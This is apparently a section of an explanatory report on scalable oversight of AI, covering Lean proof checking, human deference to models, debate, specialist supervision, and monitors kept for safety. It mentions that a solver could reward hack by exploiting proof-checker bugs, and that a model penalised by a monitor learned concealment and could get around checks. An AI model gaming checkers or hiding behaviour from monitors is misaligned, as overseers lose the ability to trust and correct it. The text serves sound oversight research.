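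Two months later, Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. The company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed many small mistakes in the published arguments and 34 problems that were more noteworthy. The most substantial problem concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

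People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone restricted $a$, $b$ and $c$ to odd numbers, the theorem would be trivial, because $a^n + b^n$ would be even and $c^n$ would be odd. Lean would accept the short proof, and a careless reader might think it proved Fermat's theorem.

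Anthropic could compare its statement with one already in Lean's main library, which experts have checked. The statement of the classification is harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard writes on Xena that he has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. He also examined the Lean code that OpenAI released with 290 of its mathematical results. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

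Proof assistants are software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch between two ways Lean handled text. One treated a certain piece of text as empty, and the other treated it as containing words. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits could "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. This bug was outside the kernel, and anyone who checked which axioms the proof used would have noticed an extra one. The release notes for Lean (2026) report a worse bug, in the kernel itself, that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement. An independent checker lacked that bug but had another. The developers fixed these problems quickly.

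A solver trained to get its proofs accepted could reward hack by exploiting such a bug. The kernel can check proofs without the solver's mathematical skill, but its programmers must stay better than the solver at finding bugs. Trail of Bits found the text bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Running several independent checkers helps, because a false proof then has to exploit a different bug in each.

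The method extends to computer programs if someone can state formally what a program should do, but not to questions such as whether a medical treatment is worth its side effects or a policy is fair, because nobody can write a formal statement that captures them.

### Helping the supervisor

A person still has to judge the work on questions like these, and the obvious remedy is to give that person more help. Early results looked good. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, people who questioned an unreliable AI assistant did better than people working alone and better than the assistant alone.

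Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the assistant were less often right, and those who exchanged none did best. This suggests that many answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. The table shows what this strategy achieves with two assistants for a person who feels sure about half of a set of yes-or-no questions, gets 95% of those right, and would otherwise guess the rest.

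| Assistant alone | Person alone | Person who defers when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| 99% | 72.5% | 97% |

The person and the weaker assistant do better together than either does alone, even though the person never checks any answers. But the person makes the result worse when the assistant is stronger. Success with the weaker assistant is therefore little evidence that people can supervise a very capable model.

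In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 people without relevant expertise judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about surgery, law and Lojban. The participants knew that most but not all of the answers were right. They spent about 20 minutes per question looking for evidence online, and half of them also received a list of things to look up that GPT-4 had written. Those with the list judged correctly 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while accepting every answer would have given 75%.

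The research made people more confident in the model's answers even when the answers were wrong. When they found no contrary evidence, many participants took that as confirmation. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", so the AI had to be correct. Experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions about the wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson toward the truth.

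Deference to a model can limit what human audits of its judgments establish. In the *RSI-Prime* study, human reviewers checked 400 of GLM-5.3's assessments of decision quality and accepted 390. But they saw the model's verdict and reasons before giving their own, so the agreement may partly reflect deference.

The broader evidence on teams is similar. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed 74 studies in which people and AI systems did the same task separately and together. An earlier analysis of these studies found that the pairs did worse, on average, than the better partner alone. They tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, but to do worse when it was the AI, as it would be when a model exceeds its supervisor.

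Berger and colleagues argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants received the AI's explanations but not the correct answers, the human-AI pairs did clearly worse than the better partner alone, with an effect size of −0.31. When they received both, the estimated effect was 0.3, though the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the gap. If feedback is the cause, people supervising models on tasks with no known answer can't get the feedback they need from those tasks, though they could still practice on tasks that have one.

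### Critiques and debate

An AI critic can point out flaws that a person would miss. Recchia and colleagues tested models on the *FindTheFlaws* material. On difficult medical questions, the best model correctly described the error in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. The models were much weaker on arguments that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason, which process supervision exists largely to catch. When such arguments were about computer programs, the best model explained the fault in 40% of them, and human experts in 26%. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some of these cases may have been ambiguous.

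In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. A lie should be harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But that adviser is easy to beat, since real models usually give the answer they consider best. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed people who consulted a leading model that gave the answer it considered best.

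Newer results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterward. Weaker AI judges did not correct themselves, which matters because training needs far more judgments than people can supply. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate improves the rewards a weak AI judge gives. The two studies test different things, since the first is about whether judges give up mistaken beliefs they already hold.

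A debater can also mislead without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the way a debater presents true evidence affects how a judge interprets it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) therefore has the two models cooperate instead of compete, working together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. This makes a weak judge's task easier, but it will fail if the disagreement does not reduce to anything simple, or if both models make the same mistake.

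Even a good check fails if people carry it out badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for this by stating its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If these rates are 10% and 5%, a false claim survives one check at most 15% of the time, and three independent checks at most about 0.3%. But someone already inclined to believe the model will probably make the same mistake each time, and then the extra checks add little.

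The 2026 review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early to rank debate, step grading and similar methods for agents in real use. The evidence for step grading comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where many steps have checkable answers.

### Specialists who only rule things out

Some tasks need knowledge from several fields, and no single person has all of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking each specialist for only a partial judgment. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient can often still rule out heart disease.

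Such answers are enough to estimate how often a model is right. Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers, and a specialist rules out one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of the $K-1$ wrong ones. A correct model never chooses the ruled-out answer, and a mistaken model chooses it once in $K-1$ times. If the model's answer is the ruled-out one in a share $c$ of cases, its accuracy is

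$$A = 1 - (K-1)\,c.$$

If there are five possible diseases and a conflict in 5% of cases, the model is right 80% of the time. Estimating this accuracy takes nearly five times as many labels as it would with full diagnoses. The method can also use ordinary labels where they exist. The researchers used the specialists' answers to improve an AI agent as well as to test one.

The method's weak point is its assumption that every wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out. If specialists mostly exclude diseases that nobody would suspect, the model will rarely conflict with them. If this halved the conflicts in the example to 2.5%, the estimated accuracy would rise to 90% even though the model was no better. Asking a randomly chosen specialist about each case would reduce this problem. The method also evaluates final answers rather than steps, and it needs a list of possible answers that includes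 the right one.

Step supervision would also benefit from having each specialist object only to steps in their own field, since they would make fewer false objections than someone who has to grade everything. However, nobody would then be responsible for checking that the steps fit together, and a plan can fail even if each specialist finds nothing wrong with their part.

### Keeping checks for safety

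Some checks are worth keeping after they have stopped improving a model's work, just as experienced surgeons keep their checklists. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a rule that it cannot, for example, transfer money or delete a database without permission. A supervisor who can't follow the agent's reasoning can still see that it is asking to transfer money. Such a rule will not stop a harmful plan that uses only permitted actions.

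*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a more flexible check on deployed agents, with formal guarantees. It builds on research into agents that avoid drastic side effects, and on conformal methods, which use past cases to set a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. For example, a developer could score past actions for risk and set the cut-off so that no more than 1% of the harmful ones would have passed. Such guarantees generally assume that new cases resemble the old ones. A more capable agent may act in ways the old cases do not cover, so the developer would have to set the cut-off again for each new model.

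Developers should also keep their monitors' signals out of training, to avoid the kind of concealment that followed Google's accidental penalty. Complete separation is impossible, because a developer who sees a warning will want to fix the cause and may end up releasing whichever version triggers the fewest warnings. But choosing one of ten finished versions encourages concealment far less than training on millions of rewarded attempts does.

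The main objection is that every check has drawbacks and that developers will be under pressure to remove it. If a monitor stops 1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 200 actions per task would be stopped at least once in 87% of its tasks, and its users would soon ask for the monitor to be removed. To interrupt only 2% of tasks, the monitor could stop no more than about one harmless action in 10,000. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that keeps a check its rivals have dropped may have a slower product.

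The drawbacks of a safety check depend on where it operates. Step grades and MONA change what a model learns, so a mistaken supervisor can leave it permanently less capable. A limit on actions or a monitor outside training slows work and blocks some of it, but the model keeps its abilities, and the developer can loosen the check later. This is a reason to move safety checks out of training where possible. MONA's designers would object that a model trained without their method may already have learned to get around such checks.

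A check that rarely stops anything is especially easy to remove, because it looks useless whether the agent is behaving well or the check is failing. Developers can tell the difference by planting violations and counting how many the check catches. If it catches most of them, they at least know what protection they would lose by removing it.
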